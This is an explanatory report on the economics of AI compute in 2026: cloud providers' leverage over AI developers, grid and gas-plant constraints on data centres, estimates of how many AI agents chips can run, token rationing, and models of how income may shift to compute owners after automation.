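Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own stakes in Anthropic, which give them another reason to keep it in business but little say in how it is run. Anthropic's "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Amazon has agreed to keep its stake to 12% or less. They have more influence through funding they have not yet provided. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets, so if Anthropic's sales slipped, it could lose that money just when it needed it.

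### When cloud companies have cut customers off

On the night of 10 January 2021, Amazon suspended the hosting account of the social network Parler after about a day's notice, and the site went offline. Parler was popular with Donald Trump's supporters, some of whom had used it before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Amazon had reported 98 posts that it said encouraged violence, and decided that Parler couldn't moderate its users well enough to meet Amazon's rules.

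Parler sued the next day, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued. The judge found that the contract appeared to let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. Parler came back in mid-February with a smaller hosting company, after about five weeks offline.

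In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its Microsoft email and other services. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49% of it. Indian law didn't require Microsoft to act, and Nayara said it had paid for the services in full. Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within two days, before the court ruled, and Nayara withdrew the case. By then Nayara had moved its email to an Indian provider.

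Two months later, Microsoft took narrower action against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it disabled the unit's access to some storage and AI services. Microsoft said it based the decision on its own business records, without looking at the unit's data. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud.

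An owner can stop a tenant's work faster than a court can intervene, and may do so because of a foreign government's rules or bad publicity. But Parler and Nayara needed ordinary servers, storage or email, which dozens of companies sell. An AI developer that lost 500,000 H100-equivalents couldn't find as many idle chips in five weeks, or probably in a year. On the other hand, Parler and Nayara brought in a negligible part of Amazon's and Microsoft's revenue, so their cases are weak evidence of how a cloud company would treat a tenant that had promised it $100 billion.

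### Who would decide in a dispute

Suppose Google objected to something that Anthropic's agents were doing on its chips, and Anthropic refused to stop. Google could shut the agents down that day. Anthropic could sue, but unless a judge quickly ordered Google to restore service, its customers would be looking for alternatives while it waited for damages. Anthropic would move what it could to Amazon, Microsoft and its other suppliers, and would probably pause research to keep serving paying customers. So in the short run, Google would decide what ran on its own chips. But it wouldn't gain the right to run Anthropic's models for its own purposes, and it couldn't stop Anthropic from doing the same work in other companies' data centres unless those companies also refused to host it or a government ordered them to refuse.

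Google would probably get its way on small matters with a threat like that. But if it demanded, for example, that Anthropic stop selling coding agents that compete with Gemini, Anthropic would have good reason to accept the disruption and leave.

Over several years, the outcome would depend on which side could replace the other more easily. Anthropic has time to sign with new suppliers and fill its own buildings, if it keeps earning or borrowing enough. Google can wait for contracts to expire and then give the chips to someone else. At the end of 2026 compute is scarce, which favours owners, but they still compete for the two tenants whose contracts make up most of the market.

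That competition protects Anthropic and OpenAI only while owners earn more by renting chips out than by using them. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had more chips there than Grok could use. If Google's or SpaceX's own agents could do most paid work as well as Anthropic's, those companies would lose much less by keeping their chips, and the companies renting from them would have little to bargain with once their contracts ended.

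## Can electricity supply decide who gets the next data centres?

A company that can buy or rent AI chips still has to find electricity for them, and in the United States a large new grid connection usually takes years. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American data centres will add 21 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. It expects the grid to gain barely 15 gigawatts of round-the-clock supply a year, some of which factories and homes will need. It estimates that the country's spare capacity will run out in 2027.

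### Why a grid connection takes years

When a developer asks for 500 megawatts, the utility first studies what it would have to build to carry the extra load. It may need a new substation with large transformers, which change the voltage, new high-voltage lines, or another power station. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that approval can take as long as a decade. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise power for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available, often without paying a penalty.

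| Step | Time needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approval for a large grid connection | years, in some cases a decade |
| Delivery of a large gas turbine | 3–4 years |
| Delivery of a power station's main transformer | 3–4 years |
| Planning and building a combined-cycle gas plant | 4–6 years in some regions |

The last three figures are estimates by industry analysts Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who put the historical wait for turbines and transformers at about 18 months. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat from one turbine to drive a second, so it gets more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build.

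Solar farms, wind farms and batteries take under two years to build on average, according to Earthjustice's *Powering the AI Race*. But solar farms in one region all produce power during the same hours, so each new one does less to help the grid supply a data centre that runs all night.

### Power plants beside the data centre

Many developers are building their own gas plants on site rather than waiting for a grid connection. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power, because the electricity reaches the chips without passing through the utility's meter. Musk's AI company, an early example, began bringing mobile gas turbines to its Memphis sites in 2024 and now has nearly 60, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. In Virginia, a utility told Vantage Data Centers that it couldn't connect a new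 site for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight turbines, which have powered the whole site since September 2025.

An off-grid power plant needs spare machines in case some fail, which makes it expensive. AI companies have cut this cost by tolerating more interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for many of the AI data centres it builds for itself to run 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours offline a year, compared with about five minutes under the traditional target of 99.999%.

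Developers have also found ways around the turbine shortage. Martos (2026), of the non-profit Global Energy Monitor, found that the capacity of gas engines planned for data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 gigawatts. Engines are less efficient than combined-cycle plants, but manufacturers can deliver them much sooner. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres, up from 12 a year earlier.

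Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), written with the Better Data Center Project, counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to American data centres, equal to almost a quarter of the country's peak electricity demand. Martos, using a different database, counted 189 gigawatts, but found only 16.9 gigawatts under construction. More than half of the projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines.

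Most of the 177 gigawatts will probably never run. Historically, about 30% of proposed American gas plants have started operating, according to a Cleanview estimate that Human Progress cites, and at that rate about 53 gigawatts would run. S&P Global expected on-site plants to support only 22–32 gigawatts of data-centre demand, out of the 186 gigawatts of data centres for which developers had announced on-site power. In November 2026 Cleanview counted 4.9 gigawatts operating and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, Newsroom America reports. So about 20 gigawatts seems fairly certain, and 30 to 50 gigawatts by the early 2030s seems plausible if demand for AI holds up.

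Construction may be going faster than expected. Earlier in the year, Cleanview forecast 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 by the end of 2027. The November count had almost reached the bottom of the 2027 range, although the forecast and the count may measure capacity slightly differently.

### Who owns the plants

There is no full list of who owns these plants. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* describes analysts piecing together clues to link them to hyperscalers. The known ownership and funding arrangements vary. Musk's company bought some turbines and leased others. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy plans to spend $12.9 billion on seven gas plants for one Meta campus. Anthropic has bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), which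 estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at its contracted sites.

The largest project involves the US government. SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, is developing a data centre in Pike County, Ohio, with 8 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and OpenAI will lease it. Latitude Media (2026) reports that SB Energy will own the data centre and operate a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant to supply it, but the federal government will own the plant. Japan is providing $33.3 billion under a trade and investment agreement. OpenAI would then depend on future administrations for its power supply, as well as on SB Energy and its chip supplier.

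### Contracts that outlast the chips

A gas plant takes decades to pay for itself, so its lenders want a customer who will commit for decades. Global Data Center Hub, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that some of the company's power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Like Anthropic's cloud contracts, these agreements include minimum payments. At some planned sites with their own gas plants, Anthropic will also pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

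With five-year chip leases, Anthropic could replace its chips three times during one 20-year power contract. If it stopped paying after eight years, the owner of the chips could take them back and rent them to someone else. The owner of an off-grid gas plant would have more trouble, because the plant may have no power line to any other customer. The plant's lenders are relying mostly on Anthropic's ability to keep paying until the late 2040s.

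Utilities now often ask developers for large deposits or letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't) before they start work, which favours companies with strong credit. Microsoft and Google can usually back such commitments with their own finances. OpenAI has needed help from Nvidia, which has guaranteed up to $105 billion to help it lease the Ohio site. Anthropic's credit is now good enough that it has guaranteed a data-centre provider's power contract for up to $500 million.

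A power project can stall without a creditworthy customer. Fermi America announced a huge private power grid in Texas, called Project Matador, but it hadn't signed a tenant, and without one it couldn't raise the money to build. Its website describes the project as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months.

### Who can refuse

A developer that builds its own power plant needs less from the utility, but it still needs permits and usually a gas pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fuelled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Cleanview expects the site to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with compute in nine batches, and seven of those batches depend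 on that plant.

Local governments decide how landowners can use their land, which gives them a chance to stop a project before it reaches the state. Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan, tried this in 2025. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre of more than one gigawatt there, and Oracle would operate it for OpenAI. On 10 September the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland. Two days later, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, Related Digital and the landowners sued the township for "exclusionary zoning". Michigan law doesn't let a local government ban a type of land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it.

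The board agreed to settle within weeks. Every member except the supervisor, Jim Marion, voted for the settlement after more than two hours in private with the planning commission and lawyers, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The settlement let the project go ahead, and in return Related Digital accepted restrictions on how it could use the property and agreed to pay $8 million for local fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for a community fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The board may well have feared that it would lose in court and get the data centre without the money.

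Residents had even less success. The state regulator approved the project's power contract with the utility, DTE. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, asked to join the lawsuit, alleging that the board had broken Michigan's Open Meetings Act by not voting on the settlement in public. A judge refused her request in February 2026, weeks after construction began. In May the township's treasurer resigned because of death threats, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*.

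Other places have paused all new data centres instead of rejecting one. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to do so. In July New York became the first state to impose a pause, according to *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). The state's pause stops permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Other governors and legislatures have been wary of following. So far the pauses have probably moved more data centres than they have prevented, since developers can go to places like Texas, where Martos counted 77 gigawatts of gas plants planned for data centres.

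The federal government has mostly tried to work around local opposition. In March 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary pledge for developers to bring their own power, to answer complaints about household bills. In Ohio it has provided federal land and aims to finish the environmental review in seven months. An executive order in December 2025 called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but exempted most state rules on data-centre infrastructure. State legislatures could also overrule their own towns, but this is unlikely because data centres are so unpopular, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026).

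### The cost of power for one gigawatt

Electricity is a small part of the price of running AI chips, so scarce electricity will raise costs only a little. Some people think access to it will nonetheless decide which companies lead in AI, while others expect the small rise in costs to be its only effect.

A data centre that can draw one gigawatt and uses 70% of that on average would consume about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what large American industrial customers pay, the annual electricity bill would be about $490 million. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. That is about $16 billion a year per gigawatt.

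| For one gigawatt | Amount per year | Share of the Nscale price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute in the Nscale deal | $16.3 billion | 100% |
| Rent for a building with a power connection | about $2 billion | 12% |
| Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.5 billion | 3% |
| Electricity at $160 per megawatt-hour | $1.0 billion | 6% |

22V Research (2026) estimated the rent. Cleanview puts an AI data centre's revenue lower than the Nscale price, at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, which would make electricity 4–5% of revenue at the ordinary price. Even the uncapped fuel costs in Anthropic's contracts look manageable, since a rise in gas prices from $4 to $8 per million British thermal units would add roughly $200 million a year to the cost of running a gigawatt.

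Building a power plant adds little to the cost of a data centre. Martos assumes $1.4–2 billion per gigawatt, depending on the type of plant. Some plants cost much more, since the Japanese funding for the Ohio plant comes to $3.6 billion per gigawatt. But Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips and other computing equipment, so even the Ohio figure would add only about 14%.

Delay costs much more than high electricity prices do. A company that opens a one-gigawatt site a year late gives up $10–16 billion of revenue. It also avoids some costs, particularly if it hasn't bought the chips yet. But even if only a fifth of the revenue were profit, opening a year earlier would be worth $2–3 billion, enough to pay double for electricity for four to six years.

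Higher prices don't quickly end the electricity shortage. All the leading companies can afford expensive power, so a company can't get ahead just by paying more. It also needs to have ordered equipment early, found a site with a pipeline and a supportive state government, and persuaded lenders that it will pay for 20 years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company whose main sites were delayed from 2027 to 2029 could fall far behind.

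Until about 2028, electricity supply could well decide which of the leading companies has the most compute in a given year. It is much less likely to shut any of them out permanently. They can buy engines to generate their own electricity, run with less backup or build abroad, including in the Gulf states, and each of them has many sites. A smaller company with one site and weak credit has fewer options, and would probably have to rent compute from a company that had already secured electricity.

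## How many AI agents can a given amount of compute run?

Once a data centre has chips and power, the number of AI agents it can run depends on how many tokens the chips produce and how many tokens the work takes. Dividing one by the other gives a count of "digital workers":

$$\text{digital workers} = \frac{\text{tokens the chips produce per day}}{\text{tokens an agent needs to do one person's daily work}}$$

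Companies rarely publish the numerator, and estimates of the denominator differ by a factor of 30 or more, so any estimate of how many agents can run is rough.

### Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied the formula to OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At their rated speed these chips could do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. But chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumed they reached only 5–30% of that speed, or around 10^25 operations a day.

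OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-5 is. Epoch AI guessed that it uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token. Each of those weights takes two operations, so producing a token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could then produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The researchers also estimated output from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each averaged 4,000 tokens, and other customers' software added another 25%, the total would be 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

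Epoch AI took the speed at which people think to be about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour working day. By that measure, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. However, a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. In tests by METR, a research organisation, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour.

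| Measure of one person's working day | Amount per day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Estimated processing speed of a brain | about 10^20 operations | about 100,000 |

Combining the thinking-speed and software-task measures gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's working population.

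Some earlier forecasts used the method in the last row, dividing the available compute by the brain's estimated speed of about 10^15 operations a second. This gives a much lower count because it assumes that a model needs as much processing as a brain to do the same work. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could write at human thinking speed (about eight tokens a second) using 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times less than the brain estimate. The software tasks suggest that GPT-5 has to write 3 to 30 tokens for each token's worth of human thought, but even then it would need less processing than the brain estimate. Estimates of the brain's speed are also very uncertain.

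### Measured agents per chip

Since June 2026, a direct test of how many agents a chip can run has made some of these guesses unnecessary. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, recorded coding agents as they fixed bugs in public software. It replays those sessions on a set of chips and adds agents until they run too slowly (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The agents in these tests ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

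Nvidia reports that, with each agent writing 30 tokens a second, one of its GB300 chips ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran 1.4. That is a 41-fold difference, although the GB300's rated speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that a better configuration might improve its result. But much of the difference probably comes from memory and from the fast links that let 72 GB300s work as one machine. H100-equivalents measure neither, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes both.

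Nvidia also gives the GB300 result as 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would mean 61 million at a one-gigawatt site. No real site would reach that, because the test counts only the power the chips draw, not the power used by cooling, networking and other processors. Abilene's 1.02 million H100-equivalents amount to about 400,000 chips of this generation. If they all performed like GB300s, they could run about 23 million of these agents on 1.2 gigawatts, or under 20 million per gigawatt.

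### A count for the end of 2026

These measurements allow a new estimate for OpenAI, though it still needs several assumptions.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | 5.2 million H100-equivalents | assumes it tripled during 2026 |
| Part used for inference | 2.6 million | assumes the same even split as in 2025 |
| Number of chips | about 1 million GB300s | assumes the whole fleet performs like GB300s |
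| Agents running at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59 million | 57.5 per chip, measured |
| Agents running at once on a top model | 1–5 million | assumes each needs 11–58 times as much compute |
| Average number running | 0.5–2.7 million | assumes half the capacity sits idle outside peak hours |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 2–11 million | agents work 168 hours a week, people 40 |

The tripling is based on OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The GB300 assumption makes the count too high, because OpenAI still has older chips. If those chips made up a third of its compute and performed like H200s, the count would fall by about a third.

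The step from DeepSeek's model to a top model is the least certain. It uses two estimates of how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will make from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) calculates about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33–171 million on leading companies' models. The allowance for idle capacity comes from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026).

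OpenAI would have more than five times as much compute for inference as in the 2025 estimate, yet the estimated number of workers is about the same. The new count uses tests with long agent sessions and treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, so the similar result doesn't mean that agents have become less efficient.

The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes at most 864,000 tokens in eight hours. If a person's daily work took 8 million tokens, as in the worst case for GPT-5, the estimate would fall to between 200,000 and 1.2 million workers. If it took only the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a day, the estimate would rise to between 8 million and 40 million.

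Some evidence suggests that the middle of this range is about right. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta's employees each used roughly 1 million output tokens per day in one month, although those tokens helped them with their work, and replacing them could take more or fewer. *Compute as People*, from caseymilkweed's newsletter, starts instead from what AI companies charge and finds that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100, for tasks that models can already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 2.6 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 11 million people, even with half the capacity idle.

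The worldwide numbers are much larger. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027, running top models, could do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate is an upper limit, because they assume every chip runs agents day and night, with none used for training, research or adverts. By contrast, 01.me estimated that the compute available in early 2026 could support only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, each writing 100 tokens a second.

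### Long sessions and memory

An agent uses more compute as its session gets longer. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of everything in the session so far (the "KV cache"). The chip can read the weights once for hundreds of agents, but each agent has its own record. Longer records take up more memory and take more time to read, so the chip can serve fewer agents.

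Agents reread a great deal. In one set of AI research tasks that caseymilkweed cites, a typical eight-hour run read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, used about five times as many tokens as people did, mostly to reread what they had already seen. A chip can store its calculations for text it has already read instead of repeating them, but the stored results take up memory. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving some of these results to slower memory and disks to make room.

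Epoch AI calculated how much this reduces the world's supply of tokens. It modelled the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, and adjusted the model to match 111 real tests. It assumed all the chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, and that users would require at least 35 tokens a second. The last column divides the supply by that speed.

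| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of agents by a factor of 40. Input length could matter as much as the number of chips, because more ambitious jobs usually need longer sessions.

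### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year. The number of tokens Google processed had risen by about that much in a year, and so had the total across all providers, by one estimate.

The researchers also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees, or as Apple's engineers can under a reported allowance of $300 a day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips in the table could supply 4 billion tokens a second for typical coding requests, but would fall far short if every session were long.

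Supply has grown somewhat faster than forecast. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that capacity for agent work had grown nearly twice as much as compute, which rose 2.6-fold. New chips have improved more in memory and communication than in speed. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, may continue this trend. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia reported early results of up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent work, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results.

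Even so, 4.6-fold growth is well short of tenfold. But the demand figures are weak because they add together tokens from small and large models. A billion tokens of search summaries may use much less compute than a billion from a top coding agent. If most of the growth was in small models, the shortage for a given model would be less severe than the totals suggest.

### Why fewer agents would do useful work

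All these counts apply only to tasks that models can already do. METR's tasks involve software, and many jobs include work that no current model can do, however many tokens it uses. Epoch AI stressed that its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

People also have to check much of the work. If a person needs half an hour to review eight hours of an agent's work, one reviewer could keep up with 16 agents, and 10 million agents would need more than 600,000 full-time reviewers. If checking took four hours, they would need 5 million. In that case, a company could easily run short of qualified reviewers before chips.

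Agents that write at 30 tokens a second are more than three times as fast as human thought, and the same chips can run fewer agents much faster. Nvidia describes tests at up to 300 tokens a second. An owner might prefer fewer, faster agents for an urgent job, such as finding a security flaw before an attacker does, even though the chips would produce fewer tokens overall. A thousand fast agents could finish some projects sooner than ten thousand slow ones, especially when each step depends on the last.

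### Compute kept for research

OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using more than half of it for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI stopped all research, it could roughly double the number of agents it runs for customers, at least on chips that suit both kinds of work, but it would risk falling behind its competitors within months. A company that believed it had already built transformative AI might make that choice, or it might put almost all of its agents to work on research instead.

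OpenAI's own researchers are already using many more agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured this use by what it would cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Growth that fast can't last long. If the researchers' agents took up just 0.1% of the company's compute, ten more doublings would use all of it. Well before then, OpenAI would have to decide how much paid work to give up for research.

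### Rationing in 2026

When customers want more tokens than a company can produce, it can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or take compute away from its own projects. Epoch AI reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was reducing customers' quotas at peak hours and offering incentives to work at other times. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes AI companies tightening usage limits and replacing flat monthly fees with charges based on use. Agents were the main cause, because a software engineer running several at once could use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user did in a year.

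Customers also got worse service. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic had frequent outages, and its attempts to free up compute accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, less capable at least three times. Anthropic took more than a month to fix one of these mistakes. Customers who pay a flat fee may not notice this kind of rationing, because they get the same number of answers but of lower quality.

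GPU rents rose in 2026, even for the H100, a four-year-old design whose rents had been falling, because demand was high enough to keep old chips in use as well as new ones.

In a longer shortage, Epoch AI expects the price of top models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones. Those users might not lose much, because small models are improving quickly and the cost of a given task keeps falling. Companies that need the best agents would be worse off. A software firm whose competitor has ten times as many top agents can't easily make up the difference with last year's model.

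However, companies don't always sell compute to the highest bidder. Google may keep chips for its own researchers even when a cloud customer would pay more than their work currently earns, and Anthropic has to choose between selling agents and using them to build the next Claude. In a shortage, whoever makes these decisions affects which companies can automate their work and how soon.

The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the chips made through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would need $2.6–5.3 trillion of revenue a year. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, and demand could rise to meet the supply. If it doesn't, the companies that built the data centres will compete for customers, and a firm that one of them turns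 away will have little trouble finding another supplier.

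## Why might income go to the owners of compute after automation?

Workers in rich countries have long received roughly 60% of national income, which economists call the labour share. The rest, the capital share, goes to people who own land, buildings, machines and companies. Compute is still a small part of that capital. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. But if AI agents could do every job, an employer could choose between paying a person and renting chip time for the same work. Several economists have tried to work out who would get the income then.

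### Restrepo's model

The clearest argument that it would go to compute comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. His model treats the economy as a long list of tasks that people or compute can do:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here X is how much of a task gets done, L is how much of it people do, and Q is the compute assigned to it. α is how much compute it takes to match one person. If α is 20, then 20 units of compute can replace one worker. If no amount of compute could do the task, α is infinite.

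One of the model's two premises is that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some tasks might still need so much compute that employers would rather pay a person. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy and computer-controlled machines as part of compute. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether a patient would really insist on a human therapist over a system that is as good as a team of the world's best and available at any hour.

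The other premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 recently, and that the ceiling could be as high as 10^54.

Restrepo divides tasks into bottlenecks and supplementary work. Bottlenecks are tasks the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, and if the supply of one stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and, he suspects, academic economics.

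### What happens as compute grows

In this model, compute ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. Suppose compute did only half of these tasks and people did the rest. As compute grew, output from the automated half would keep growing, while output from the other half stayed fixed. The scarce output would become so valuable that moving some compute to those tasks would be profitable. People might still do them, but alongside machines.

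Once that happens, a worker who does a task frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, and that is all the worker adds. If every task is a bottleneck, total output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. The plus sign is the important part. In today's economy, better equipment usually makes each worker more productive. In this one, doubling the compute adds output but does nothing for the workers.

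Pay can't rise above the price of the compute that could replace the worker, because an employer would rent the compute instead. People in supplementary work earn less than that price, or employers would have automated their jobs too. Labour's share of income is therefore at most

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

and it approaches zero as Q grows.

Suppose there are 100 workers, and one unit of compute can replace one worker and produce one unit of output a year.

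| Units of compute | Total output | Each worker's pay | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but inequality depends on who owns the compute. If the 100 workers owned the 10,000 units equally, each would have an income of 101. If one of them owned it all, that person would have 10,001 and the other 99 would have 1 each.

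Estimates of chip supply suggest that labour's share of income could collapse within a decade of full automation, rather than over several generations. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, and Li and Bye estimate that the chips made through 2027 could do the work of 140 to 700 million of them. If AI could do every job with the compute per worker that this estimate assumes, labour's share would start at 83–96%. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of compute grew at that rate, labour's share would fall below 10% in four to six years. This isn't a forecast, because current models can't do most jobs and the world has few robots for the physical ones.

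### Would workers be worse off?

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Workers who could produce more without AI than they earned alongside it could set up an AI-free zone and work as before. A competitive economy would already have put them to their best use, so their pay must be at least what they could produce in the zone. The argument applies only to workers' total pay, and some workers could lose a great deal. It also fails if land or energy is scarce, because workers in the zone would have to outbid data centre owners for it.

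Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that he compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and they think it is unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest. They cite research finding that pay has tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

How suddenly automation affects wages would depend on whether compute or algorithms limit it. If compute is scarce, employers automate a job gradually as chips become available, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful but automating a job requires a better algorithm, a breakthrough can automate it almost at once. Workers whose last unautomated task is automated this way take a sudden pay cut, because their skill is no longer scarce. Both limits seemed to matter in 2026, since chips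 were scarce and there were still many jobs that no model could do.

### Why machines have raised wages until now

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated over the generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

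They think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. A carpenter gets little use from a third hammer. As investors accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, and the workers who use them earn more. The evidence for this is fairly good. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has also stayed between 20% and 40%.

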